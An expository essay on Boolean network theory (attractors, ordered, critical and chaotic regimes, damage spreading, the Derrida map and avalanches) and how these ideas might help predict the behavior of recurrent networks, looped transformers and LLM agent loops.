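# Order and Chaos in Boolean Networks as a Guide to Predicting Recurrent and Agentic Models

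## Boolean networks and their three regimes

A Boolean network is a set of units, each either on (1) or off (0). A fixed logical rule determines each unit's next value from the current values of some of the units. Biologists and physicists have studied these networks since the 1960s, mostly as simplified models of how genes switch one another on and off. Much of the theory deals with where a network ends up after running for a long time, and whether changing one unit's starting value still makes a difference later.

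The same questions come up about AI systems whose output becomes part of their next input. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes routines for its coding agent, Claude Code, that start on a schedule or after some event, with no human present, and keep running until someone turns them off. The person responsible for such a routine would like to know what it will be doing after a thousand steps, and whether one odd line in an early bug report could still affect it by then. The vocabulary for these questions is easiest to learn on a very small Boolean network, because anyone can work out its behavior with pencil and paper, which nobody can do for a language model.

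### A network of three units

Take three units, A, B and C. At each step A becomes 1 if B and C are both 1, and otherwise becomes 0. B becomes 1 if at least one of A and C is 1. C becomes 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. In logical terms A follows an AND rule, and B and C follow OR rules. All three change at the same moment, on the basis of the values from the step before. (Luque and Solé, in *Lyapunov Exponents in Random Boolean Networks*, work with this network too. Their text lists the third rule as AND, but the values they compute for it are those of OR.)

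We write the network's state as the values of A, B and C, in that order, so 101 means A and C are on and B is off. Three units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, few enough to list.

| State now | Next state | Where the run ends | Steps until it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | stays at 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 010 | alternates between 001 and 010 | 0 |
| 010 | 001 | alternates between 001 and 010 | 0 |
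| 011 | 111 | stays at 111 | 1 |
| 100 | 011 | stays at 111 | 2 |
| 101 | 011 | stays at 111 | 2 |
| 110 | 011 | stays at 111 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | stays at 111 | 0 |

An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that the network ends in and does not leave by itself. This network has three: the fixed points 000 and 111, and the cycle of 001 and 010. The basin of an attractor is the set of all states from which the network ends there, including the attractor's own states. The basin of 111 has five states, that of the cycle has two, and 000 has only itself. The remaining term is transient, for a state that lies on no attractor: the network can pass through 011, 100, 101 or 110 once, and never comes back. (The definition that Drossel (2007), in *Random Boolean Networks*, gives is stricter. It counts a cycle as an attractor only if some state outside it leads into it, and by that test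 only 111 qualifies.)

Every run of such a network ends on an attractor. The number of states is finite, so the network must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and because the rules are fixed, the same sequence then repeats. However, a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ states, and this argument alone does not rule out a run visiting a large part of them before it repeats.

We can measure the effect of a small change by running two copies of the network from states that differ in one unit and counting, at each step, the units in which they differ. That count is the Hamming distance between the two states. Physicists call the difference damage, though nothing is broken. Suppose one copy starts at 101 and the other at 001, so that only A differs. After one step the copies are at 011 and 010, and after two they are at 111 and 001. From then on the first stays at 111 while the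 second alternates between 001 and 010. The Hamming distance is 1 at the start, 1 after one step, and 2 from the second step on.

If we flip C instead, the second copy starts at 100. Both copies then move to 011, so the damage is gone after one step. If we flip B, the copies start at 101 and 111, move to 011 and 111, and agree one step later. So for the same network and starting state, whether a change fades or permanently sends the run to another attractor depends on which unit we flip.

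The theory therefore works with averages. There are 24 ways to pick one of the eight states and flip one unit in it. Across all 24, the average number of units that differ one step later is exactly 1. This average is the growth factor, and most of what follows depends on whether it is above or below 1.

The network's attractors differ in how well they withstand flipping one unit. The network returns to 111 after any of the three possible flips there. Each of the nine possible flips from 000 or from the cycle moves it to a different attractor. Larger networks can be much more stable. Walker (1987) reports Kauffman's 1969 finding that random networks with two inputs per unit have a probability of about 0.9 of returning to the same cycle after a one-unit flip.

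### Kauffman's random networks

Interest in attractors came from the puzzle of how cells with the same DNA can differ, as when red blood cells make hemoglobin and white blood cells make antibodies. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (Bornholdt and Kauffman, 2019) recounts that in 1963 François Jacob and Jacques Monod described a hypothetical circuit of two genes that repress each other. The circuit is stable with either gene on and the other off. The same genes thus have two lasting patterns of activity, and on this view a cell type is an attractor.

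Stuart Kauffman wanted to know whether the idea could work for a whole genome, when hardly anyone knew which genes controlled which. In 1967 he spent three months at MIT with Warren McCulloch, who was studying how accurately a nerve net must be wired to function. The link between gene networks and neural networks is therefore as old as the subject. A neuron plausibly switches on when its summed input passes a threshold, but in *BEHAVIOR OF GENE NETS* Kauffman saw no reason to expect that of genes, so he and McCulloch allowed every possible logical rule. They fixed only the number of units, N, and the number of inputs to each unit, K.

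The full proposal appeared in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). In a random Boolean network, or Kauffman network, each of the N units gets K randomly chosen units as inputs and a randomly chosen logical rule. The wiring and rules stay fixed while the network runs. Running many such networks shows what nearly all of them have in common. Bornholdt and Kauffman compare this approach to Maxwell's treatment of a gas, which gives the distribution of molecular speeds without following any one molecule.

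In *A proposal for using the ensemble approach to understand genetic regulatory networks* (2004), Kauffman writes that nobody, himself included, thinks real gene networks are random after 3.8 billion years of selection. But he hoped that some large-scale features are so common among networks of a given kind that selection did not need to build them. A genome of 30,000 on/off genes has 2 to the power of 30,000 states, a number with some nine thousand digits, while he puts the number of human cell types at about 265. Something must keep almost all of those states from lasting. If cell types are attractors, a cell that returns to its old pattern after a disturbance has kept its type, and one that moves to another attractor has differentiated.

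The 1969 paper reported that networks in which two or three others directly affect each gene behave "with great order and stability", and that noise moves them from one attractor to at most a few others. It also matched the number of attractors to the number of cell types. But in his own 2004 account, Kauffman places networks with three inputs per gene in the disordered regime, at least when the rules have no bias towards 0 or 1. According to Drossel, both the simulated attractor counts and the biological counts behind the match were wrong.

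### The ordered, critical and chaotic regimes

The sharp border between the two regimes of large random networks has held up. The growth factor determines which regime a network is in.

A network with a growth factor below 1 is ordered, or "frozen". One flipped unit changes, on average, fewer than one other unit at the next step, so the damage dies out. Kauffman suggests picturing a film of the network in which a gene is green while it keeps switching on and off and turns red once it has locked. In the ordered regime the film starts all green, but soon a connected red region spans the network, leaving a few green islands that keep switching. Damage that starts on an island cannot cross the red region. Drossel extends the argument to two copies that start in very different states, by imagining a chain of copies between them, each differing only slightly from the next. Neighbours in the chain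 become nearly identical, so the two ends do as well, and the starting state hardly matters for forecasting the network.

When the growth factor is above 1, the network is chaotic. In the film, connected green genes now span the network and surround isolated clusters of red genes. Kauffman estimates that a single flip typically alters the behavior of about 30 to 50 percent of all genes at some point, although the effects of some flips still die out. Attractors can be extremely long.

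"Chaotic" is used slightly loosely here because, as both Drossel (in one paper) and Luque and Solé (in another) point out, a finite network with fixed rules must eventually repeat itself, which strict chaos never does. Luque and Solé therefore define the chaotic regime by the spread of damage. In this regime, the difference caused by flipping one unit grows until it is comparable in size to the whole network. The network is still deterministic, so it behaves identically whenever it starts in exactly the same state, but predictions go wrong when the assumed starting state is slightly off.

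Critical networks are on the border between order and chaos, with a growth factor of 1. Changing one unit changes one other on average, but most disturbances stay small and a few reach a large part of the network. For random rules without bias, the border is at two inputs per unit.

The three-unit example also has a growth factor of 1, but calling it critical would mean little, because the regimes describe the typical behavior of large networks, where damage has room to spread and chance differences between units average out.

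### Updating all at once or one at a time

So far, we have used synchronous updating, in which all units update at the same moment, as if by a central clock. Kauffman says that real cells have no such clock. In asynchronous updating, the units update at different times. Greil and Drossel, in *The dynamics of critical Kauffman networks under asynchronous stochastic update*, study the version in which only one randomly chosen unit updates at each step.

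The three-unit network shows how much this can change. Its cycle works only because B and C swap values at the same instant. When the units instead update one at a time from 001, the outcome depends on their order. If B updates before C, it becomes 1, the state becomes 011, and the run can only end at 111. If C updates before B, it becomes 0 and the network stays at 000. Updating A at 001 changes nothing. The cycle is therefore gone, but the two fixed points survive, and 001 no longer belongs to one basin because chance determines which fixed point the run reaches.

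Random updating also requires a new definition of an attractor, since the same state can have several successors. Greil and Drossel define it as a set of states that the network ends up in, and within which some sequence of updates leads from any state to any other. They consider a ring of units that each copy their neighbor. Under synchronous updating, any pattern of 0s and 1s travels round the ring, so the number of cycles grows exponentially with the number of units. When the units update one at a time, the borders between stretches of 0s and stretches of 1s drift at random until they meet and cancel, and the only attractors left are the all-0 and all-1 states. *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling* (2020) also notes that many attractors of critical networks depend on perfect synchrony.

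The border between order and chaos depends much less on the timing of updates than the attractors do. Gershenson, in *Updating Schemes in Random Boolean Networks*, compared several schemes and found very similar critical values in all of them. A list of attractors is therefore only as reliable as the timing assumption behind it, but it seems fairly safe to assume that the regime stays the same from one scheme to another.

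### The Lyapunov exponent

For systems whose states are real numbers instead of 0s and 1s, the usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent. It is the average growth per step in the logarithm of the distance between two runs that start very close together. The runs converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive.

The definition requires a starting distance that can shrink towards zero, but the smallest possible distance in a Boolean network is one flipped unit. The review *Cellular Automata* gives this as the reason the definition cannot simply be extended to discrete systems. Luque and Solé define a counterpart by dividing the damage at each step by the damage one step earlier, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the steps. For small damage in a large random network, the result is the logarithm of the growth factor. A growth factor of 0.5 gives an exponent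 of about −0.69, 1.5 gives about 0.41, and exactly 1 gives 0. When the exponent is 0, the damage has no exponential trend, and according to *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) it typically follows a power of time.

The match is imperfect in a way that matters for the thousand-step question. At a growth factor of 1.5, one flipped unit in a network of 1,000 would become 1,000 after about 17 steps. In practice, growth slows earlier because damaged units increasingly feed into the same targets, and the damage then levels off. The exponent describes the early growth but does not give the level at which the damage settles, which it reaches long before step 1,000. In a system with continuous states, the initial difference can be arbitrarily small, and a difference of one billionth takes about 51 steps at the same rate to reach 1.

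### Recurrent networks, looped transformers and agent loops

Three kinds of AI system share the basic form of a Boolean network, in which the same rule repeatedly turns the current state into the next one.

A recurrent neural network holds a list of numbers and at each step computes a new list from the old one and any new input. A looped transformer is a language model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) write this as one function nested inside itself in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines a fixed point as a state that another pass through the block leaves unchanged. The state 111 is a fixed point of the three-unit network in the same sense.

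An agent loop runs a language model repeatedly, with its output and the results of its actions becoming part of its next input. Willison (2025) heard a short definition from Anthropic's Hannah Moran: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler loop without tools, which puts the model's latest text into a fixed prompt, runs the model, and puts the result back into the same prompt, 50 times.

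*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) stresses that the repeated rule in such a loop includes the procedure that builds the next input as well as the language model. Because the model usually picks its words partly by chance, two runs from the same start can drift apart without a flip, which never happens in a synchronous Boolean network. The closest Boolean counterpart is the network with random updating, where 001 could end at either fixed point.

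## Defining the state and the update rule of a model

The state of the three-unit network is three digits long, and nothing else about the network's past or surroundings affects its next step. The state of an AI system is harder to identify. A good test of a proposed state is whether two copies of the system that share it must also match at every later step or, if chance is involved, have the same probabilities for every later step. If the proposed state fails this test, it is missing something.

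### The state in four systems

The state of a recurrent network is a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The update rule is h′ = F(h, x), where h is the current hidden vector, x is the new input, and h′ is the next hidden vector. The weights are part of F because they stay the same while the network runs. Mathematicians call such a system driven because its next state depends on outside input as well as its current state. In an autonomous system, such as the Boolean networks described so far, the current state alone determines the next one.

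The state of a looped transformer is the set of internal vectors, one for each position in the text, that the block of layers rewrites on every pass. The prompt does not change during the looping, so each prompt defines its own autonomous system. If the block also receives the number of the current pass, that number is part of the state too.

Ordinarily a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, and reads it back in. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, skips the picking. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x, and the next x is the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

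F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

z(x) is the list of scores that the model gives to all tokens after reading the prompt and x. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are more even when the temperature T is higher. E is the table of input vectors. For the smallest model in the study, the state is 896 numbers. No input arrives, nothing is random and the text does not grow, so this system and the looped transformer are the closest of the four in form to a Boolean network. Jones points out that the two still have different update rules, and therefore different conditions for stability.

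*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines an agent's state as five items: the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment. In the paper's running example, a customer-support agent handles a refund dispute, and its environment includes the order database, the clock and the support queue. In each round, software builds a context, which is the only part of the state that the model reads. The model then writes some text, and the software turns that text into an action. The environment returns an observation, and all of this goes into the next state.

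### When part of the state is missing

Suppose a coding agent writes a file of notes at step 3 in two runs that are identical except that one run's file contains a wrong line. The software drops old text from the context, so by step 20 both contexts are the same. The damage remains in the file, but anyone who compares only the contexts will conclude that it has died out. At step 40 the agent opens the file in both runs, and the runs separate.

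The same thing happens in the three-unit network if we watch A and B but not C. Two copies that start in states 000 and 001 both look like 00. One step later, the first still looks like 00 and the second looks like 01. An observer who cannot see C would think the network is random and that damage can arise between identical copies.

Predictions can also fail when the update rule leaves out a variable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulates networks of 1,000 agents running on a small open model. Each agent decides whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts it follows have shared it. Its probability of sharing depends on both the number of sharers and the number of contacts. An agent that sees 2 sharers among 10 contacts shares with a probability of at most 0.01, while one that sees 20 among 100,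 the same fraction, shares with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Earlier work on language-model agents gave every agent the same response curve. A rule that averaged over the number of contacts underestimated how many initial sharers three of the four posts needed to start a cascade. For the fourth post, on a sparse network, it failed to predict a cascade that occurred. A rule that used both numbers predicted the cascades well.

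Researchers can check a proposed list of what belongs in a computer's state by saving that state, restoring it twice, and seeing whether the two runs match. The check is useful because nobody can list everything in a computer that might matter. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) reports such a check for simulated household robots, in which the robot repeated its sequence of actions only when the runs used the same random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). Restoration is harder with software agents. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) found that performance declined gradually when some replayed steps returned altered outputs. It warns that averaging over more samples generally cannot remove a systematic error in the replay.

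### Inputs that keep arriving

A recurrent network may read a new sensor value at every step, and an agent may read new mail, so the next state depends on the input as well as the current state. The standard way to isolate the effect of an initial disturbance is to give the disturbed and undisturbed copies the same sequence of inputs. Any later difference must then come from the disturbance. The result holds only for that sequence, because a disturbance can die out under one sequence and persist under another. If the input is constant, the recurrent network becomes autonomous and can have attractors in the strict sense.

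For agents, Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots of the environment or recordings of tool outputs. Recordings work only until the disturbed copy makes a call that the original never made, because they contain no output for that call. A restored snapshot can respond to calls from both copies. The weather is an input, but a reply to the agent's own email depends on what the agent wrote, so the mailbox (and arguably the person answering) belongs in the state.

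### Random sampling

Physicists faced the problem decades ago that chance alone can separate two copies of a system. In *An Objective Definition of Damage Spreading*, Hinrichsen, Weitz and Domany credit Kauffman with the idea of following two slightly different copies under the same noise. If both copies use the same random draws, they stay identical once their states are equal.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random numbers to sample from different language models. A common sampler, Gumbel-max, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. Two models that receive the same random numbers pick the same token whenever their probabilities are equal, and usually when they are close. The paper used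 this method to compare models fairly, and on some benchmarks it needed up to 75 percent fewer samples. To study damage, one would instead run a single model on two slightly different contexts. Tying the draws to the step number also helps, because with a single running stream, a reply that is one token longer in one copy would shift every draw after it. *CounterPlay* (2026), which restarts simulated traffic from a saved moment, uses the same draw for a given vehicle and time step in all branches.

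A flaw in using shared draws is that whether two copies converge can depend on how the update rule uses the draw, even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose a single unit becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and both copies use the same random number z between 0 and 1. If we set the unit to 1 whenever z is below 0.5, two copies that differ will agree after one step. We could instead set a unit that is now 0 to 1 when z is below 0.5, and a unit that is now 1 to 1 when z is 0.5 or more. Each copy still becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, but two copies that differ will now differ forever.

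This happens in physics models too. *Stochastic dynamics of coupled systems and spreading of damage* notes that in the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of tiny magnets that point up or down, one standard algorithm never spreads damage and another does above a certain temperature, although a single copy behaves the same under both. Hinrichsen and colleagues therefore consider every reasonable way of sharing the noise between copies and ask whether damage spreads under all of them, some of them, or none. All three cases occur in the simple model they studied. So a claim that damage spreads in a language model should name the sampler, and it is more convincing if it holds for a second one.

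The benefit of shared draws also fades as the copies move apart. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's rewards after nudging its weights in opposite directions, and found that shared seeds reduced the variance only for the smallest of three nudge sizes.

A seed also doesn't control the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the type of processor and the number of requests handled together shift token probabilities slightly, mostly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and that this can change sampled text. Even without sampling, when Jones changed only how requests were grouped, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. An experimenter who can't control the draws can instead run many pairs and measure the stochastic floor, which is how often two undisturbed runs end differently.

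### Contexts that only grow

In ordinary text generation, each new token joins the context. Farid (2026) concludes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the process therefore never returns to an earlier state. Even a model that keeps repeating one sentence is not strictly on an attractor, because each repetition lengthens the context and can change the chance of breaking out of the loop. When people speak of attractors in text generation, they mean a pattern in the recent text.

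A loop builds its next input using a context-update rule, and how long old text lasts depends on this rule. The table shows an example where the old input is "abcd" and the model writes "xy".

| Rule | Next input | How long a changed letter in the old input stays in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Append | abcdxy | For the rest of the run |
| Replace | xy | It is gone after one step |
| Clip to the last four letters | cdxy | Until newer text pushes it out |
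| Summarize | A new, shorter text | As long as the summaries keep it |

A changed letter can still have an effect after it is removed, because the model wrote "xy" while reading it. The update rules also affect what counts as a disturbance. Under the replace rule, swapping the model's output for another text replaces the entire state, so the runs differ by construction. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* avoids this by also testing a version in which the model reads the other text once, but the loop doesn't store it as the next state.

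Fixing the window size, as Jones does with a single vector, gives us back a system that can repeat. Clipping the text has the same effect on a larger scale, since there are only finitely many texts of limited length. Another approach is to study a summary of the state, such as a label for the topic or the current activity. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025) does something related by measuring how often an agent moves from one generated state to another, without modeling the network inside. As we saw when watching only A and B, two situations with the same label can have different futures. We can partly check for this by testing whether knowing the previous label as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next. If it does, the current label leaves out relevant information.

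### Weights that come from training

Kauffman's results describe what is typical of networks with random rules, whereas training sets a model's weights for a purpose. Farid measured how closely the internal vectors of different tokens align as they pass through the twelve layers of GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means that all point the same way. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80, as an idealized theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the theory's prediction did not hold there.

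We should measure a model's regime directly rather than infer it from the model's size and wiring. The critical value of two inputs per unit assumes random, unbiased rules, but a finite deterministic network must eventually repeat itself whatever its rules are.

### Measuring how far apart two runs are

For 0/1 units, the Hamming distance is enough to compare two states. In a recurrent network with real-valued units, nearly every number differs a little after a disturbance, so the length of the difference between the two state vectors is more useful. This length should be compared with the length of the vectors themselves, because two vectors that both shrink towards zero get closer even if their directions stay different.

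Texts need another step, in which an embedding model turns each one into a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* says that the text is the state and the embedding is only a projection used for measurement. Raw similarity scores tend to be high even for unrelated texts, because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so the paper recalibrates the scores against human ratings. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* embeds the latest output, the last three outputs, or the last 4,000 characters of context. These can give different numbers because they cover different amounts of history.

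Finally, one can compare what the agent did, or whether it completed the task. The person responsible for the agent usually cares about this. Comparing embeddings is a poor substitute, because an agent that keeps repeating the same false claim looks stable in an embedding.

In a test of web-browsing agents, two measures of recovery from a disturbance gave different results. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that an agent had chosen at its first step, let the agent continue, and compared the new run with the original. The two runs chose the same action in 28.1 percent of pairs one step later and in 27.3 percent two steps after that, so by this measure there was no recovery. Over the same steps, the overlap between the words on the pages they visited rose from 0.52 to 0.67 (1 would mean identical vocabulary), which looks like partial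 recovery. I trust the actions more here, because pages on one website probably share menus and other standard text, but we would need pairs of undisturbed runs to know how much agreement is normal on either measure.

### Three grades of transfer

A Boolean result can carry over to an AI system in three ways, and it will help to keep them apart from here on.

**Mathematics** means that the system meets a theorem's assumptions, so the theorem's conclusion holds. A unit that turns on when the weighted sum of its 0/1 inputs passes a threshold computes a Boolean function, so a recurrent network of such units is a Boolean network. *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (2012) writes a neural model in this form, and *Damage Spreading and Criticality in Finite Random Dynamical Networks* applies the same method to both random Boolean networks and random threshold networks.

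**Measurement** means that we can repeat the Boolean network experiment on an agent, but the theorem does not carry over. We can run two copies of the agent with the same random draws and track the distance between them. The result describes that agent over the steps we ran, and no theorem extends it to later steps or to other agents.

**Analogy** covers the rest, such as the claim that a coding agent which keeps returning to the same failed fix is "in an attractor". Such an analogy may suggest something to test, but it is not evidence. Farid applies a related scale to fifteen concepts from dynamics, marking each link to language models as proved, measured or conjectured. For text generation, Farid marks the link between repetition loops and periodic orbits as measured, and the idea that prompts have basins as conjectured.

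### Has anyone derived agent behavior from Boolean networks?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to derive the behavior of language-model agents from the theory of random Boolean networks. Some papers use a similar form of model. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes a network in which one selected agent at a time writes a new response after reading its neighbors' latest ones, while all others keep theirs. This is asynchronous updating in which each agent's state is a text instead of a 0 or 1.

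Baumann and Starnini get furthest with prediction. They measure how a single agent responds, then calculate what the population will do using the theory of threshold cascades, which is related to Boolean network theory. But their agents can only switch from not sharing to sharing, so every run ends in a fixed state and there are no cycles to explain.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, place verifiers that compute Boolean functions on a sparse random network. They use mathematics from error-correcting codes to prove thresholds for when the network can resolve all the claims it is checking. In their model, a claim can go from unresolved to resolved but never to a wrong value, so the model excludes confident mistakes, the kind of damage an overseer would worry about most.

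In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) starts from gene networks, as Kauffman did, and matches genes to agent capabilities by their inputs and outputs. Banu explicitly does not claim that the two share mechanisms or dynamics. The Boolean theory therefore offers measurements and analogies for today's agents, but the growth factor has to come from testing the agent itself.

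## Calculating whether a small change dies out or spreads

A random Boolean network is easier to analyze than an agent because its growth factor can be calculated from two numbers. These are K, the number of inputs to each unit, and p, the probability that a rule outputs 1 for any given combination of inputs, which is 0.5 when the rules have no bias. Derrida and Pomeau (1986), in *Random Networks of Automata*, derived the calculation by replacing Kauffman's network with one whose wiring and rules all change at random at every step. This method, called the annealed approximation, discards the fixed wiring that gives a network its attractors, but it still correctly locates the border between order and chaos.

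### The map from one step to the next

Two copies of the network differ in a fraction d of their units. Both copies receive the same new wiring and new rules. We want the probability that a given unit differs between the copies one step later.

Each of the unit's K inputs is equal in the two copies with probability 1 − d, so all K are equal with probability (1 − d)ᴷ. In that case the unit applies the same rule to the same inputs and gets the same value in both copies. Otherwise at least one input differs, and the two copies read the rule's output for two different combinations of inputs. These two outputs are independent random draws. The chance that one is 1 and the other 0 is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). In a large network the fraction of differing units will be very close to the probability for a single unit, so

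d(t+1) = 2p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − d(t))ᴷ]

This also holds in Kauffman's original network for a single step from randomly chosen states. The approximation begins at the second step, because by then the states of a fixed network depend on its wiring and rules. Redrawing both removes that dependence, so we can apply the same formula repeatedly.

When d is small, 1 − (1 − d)ᴷ is almost exactly Kd. The fraction of differing units is then multiplied at each step by

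growth factor = 2p(1 − p)K

and the border between order and chaos lies where this equals 1. If the units have different numbers of inputs, K becomes the average number. The table follows a difference of 1 percent of the units in four kinds of network.

| K | p | Growth factor | What happens to a 1 percent difference | Long-run difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | takes about 200 steps to halve | 0 |
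| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | reaches 37 percent after 15 steps | 38 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | reaches 48 percent after 8 steps | 48 percent |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.72 | falls below 0.04 percent after 10 steps | 0 |

Bias always lowers the growth factor, because 2p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. With four inputs per unit, the growth factor is 2 without bias and 0.72 when the rules output 1 nine times out of ten. A network with three inputs per unit becomes ordered once about 79 percent of its rule outputs are the same.

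The long-run difference is the value of d that the formula leaves unchanged. For K = 3 and p = 0.5, this condition simplifies to d² − 3d + 1 = 0, which gives d = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38 percent. Every nonzero starting difference leads to this value. Two copies that start in unrelated random states differ in about half their units, and that difference shrinks to about 38 percent. So once the damage has leveled off, we can't infer the size of the original disturbance from the size of the damage.

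If we know a network's rules, we don't need p. For each input to a unit, we find the fraction of states in which flipping that input would change the unit's value. We add up these fractions for each unit, then average the totals over all the units. In the three-unit network, A is 1 only if B and C are both 1. Flipping B matters in the half of the states where C is 1, and flipping C matters in the half where B is 1, so A's total is 1. The two units with OR rules also have totals of 1, so the average is 1, the same number we got from the 24 flips. This average is called the average sensitivity or the Derrida value, among other names.

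### A single flip can die out in a chaotic network

The map describes a fraction of a very large network, but a disturbance often starts with one unit. Whether that disturbance dies out or spreads depends partly on chance.

Drossel points out that the number of units reading a given unit varies, because each unit has randomly chosen inputs. In a large network, this number follows a Poisson distribution (the distribution for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events) with mean K. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, each reader of a damaged unit becomes damaged with probability one half, so the number of newly damaged units is also Poisson, with mean 1.5. As long as little of the network is affected, the damage spreads as a branching process, like a family tree in which every member has 1.5 children on average.

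Let q be the probability that damage starting from one unit eventually dies out. It dies out only if the line from every "child" does, and for a Poisson number of children with mean 1.5 this gives

q = e^(−1.5(1 − q))

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.417, so about 42 percent of single flips die out even though the network is clearly chaotic. Most of these disappear quickly. 22 percent of all flips change nothing at the first step, and 36 percent have died out within three steps. If the network is large enough, damage that is still present after five steps has only about a 4 percent chance of dying out later.

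With a growth factor of 1.1, about 82 percent of flips die out, so a single test in which the disturbance dies out is weak evidence that a system is ordered. If we run five tests on the K = 3 network, each flipping a different, well-separated unit, all five disturbances die out only about 1 percent of the time.

Averaging over all flips also gives a value at which hardly any run settles. About 58 percent of flips end with 38 percent of the units differing and the rest end with none, so the average is 22 percent. *Broad edge of chaos in strongly heterogeneous Boolean networks* avoids this problem in its simulations of 10,000 units by averaging only over the cases in which some difference remained.

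In the ordered network with K = 4 and p = 0.9, every disturbance dies out as long as the branching approximation holds. The total number of changes, including the first flip, averages 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6.

### Avalanches at the critical point

When the growth factor is exactly 1, the branching process always ends, but it can become very large first. The set of units that one flip reaches is often called an avalanche.

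Drossel derives the distribution of avalanche sizes by keeping a list of damaged units whose readers we haven't checked yet. The list starts with one unit. At each step, we cross off one unit and add the units it damages, which is one unit on average. The length of the list therefore follows a random walk with no trend, and the avalanche ends when the list is empty. The avalanche's size, s, is the number of units crossed off by then. For this kind of walk, the probability of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2) when s is large.

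This decline is slow, since raising the minimum size a hundredfold makes avalanches only ten times rarer. By the exact formula for a Poisson branching process, 37 percent of flips affect no other unit, and half affect at most one other. Yet about 8 percent of avalanches reach 100 units, and about 0.8 percent reach 10,000 if the network is big enough. In an infinite network, the average size would be infinite, although the typical avalanche would be tiny. In *Response of Boolean networks to perturbations*, Fretter and Drossel (2008) give the average for a finite critical network as proportional to the cube root of N, so a network with a thousand times as many units has avalanches ten times larger on average.

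A growth factor of 1 is thus a poor guide to the worst case in such a system. Even after thirty harmless disturbances in a row, the next one can still reach a large part of the network.

### Why redrawing the network works

*Evolution of overlaps between configurations in random Boolean networks* (Derrida and Weisbuch, 1986) explains why damage behaves the same way in a fixed network as in one that changes at every step.

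A unit's value depends on K units one step earlier, on K² units two steps earlier, and so on. If all these units are different, the calculation uses each rule only once, so it makes no difference whether the rules change between steps. For any fixed number of steps, the probability that all the units are different approaches 1 as the network grows.

However, the argument covers only a few steps. With K = 3, going back five steps involves 121 rules, and in a network of 16,384 units the probability that these all belong to different units is about 64 percent. Going back six steps involves 364 rules, and the probability falls to 2 percent. Even a billion units would extend the argument to only about ten steps.

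In simulations, the agreement lasts much longer. Derrida and Weisbuch ran fixed and redrawn networks for 50 steps at four sizes, from 32 to 16,384 units, averaging over 25,600 networks at the smallest size and 50 at the largest. As the size increased, both kinds approached the predicted curve, and at large sizes their results were indistinguishable. *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks* (2011) later gave the first formal proof of the border at 2p(1 − p)K = 1, while noting that some assumptions of the usual derivation do not hold in general. In *Phase transitions and memory effects in the dynamics of Boolean networks*, Mozeika and Saad (2011) solved a broad class of large fixed networks exactly and got the same equations for the fraction of 1s and the Hamming distance.

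They also found that the approximation misrepresents how a network's state relates to its own earlier states. Redrawing the rules destroys most of that relation, so the method breaks down for models with strong memory. The method also cannot count attractors directly, since the redrawn network has none. Bastolla and Parisi, in *Closing probabilities in the Kauffman model*, extended it to estimate the lengths of cycles and the sizes of basins. Their estimates of how average cycle length grows agreed well with their simulations, but the simulations also showed features that the method could not explain.

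### Where the formula fails

**Short feedback loops.** A unit that only copies itself keeps a flipped value forever, even in a deeply ordered network. The redrawn network has no such units, because nothing stays connected to itself for more than one step. In *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections*, Marcus, Turner and colleagues (2026) simulated fixed networks of 1,500 units. When units had 1.5 inputs on average, two copies of a network started from unrelated states became equal almost everywhere, as the map predicts. A few units could keep changing. In one example, these were two loops of two units each, plus the units downstream of them. In large ordered networks such loops contain only a handful of units, so Fretter and Drossel conclude that the probability of a random flip reaching a loop falls in proportion to 1/N. That probability does not apply to a disturbance aimed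 at a loop. The agent's file of notes is roughly analogous to a self-copying unit, because it kept a wrong line long after the context had dropped it.

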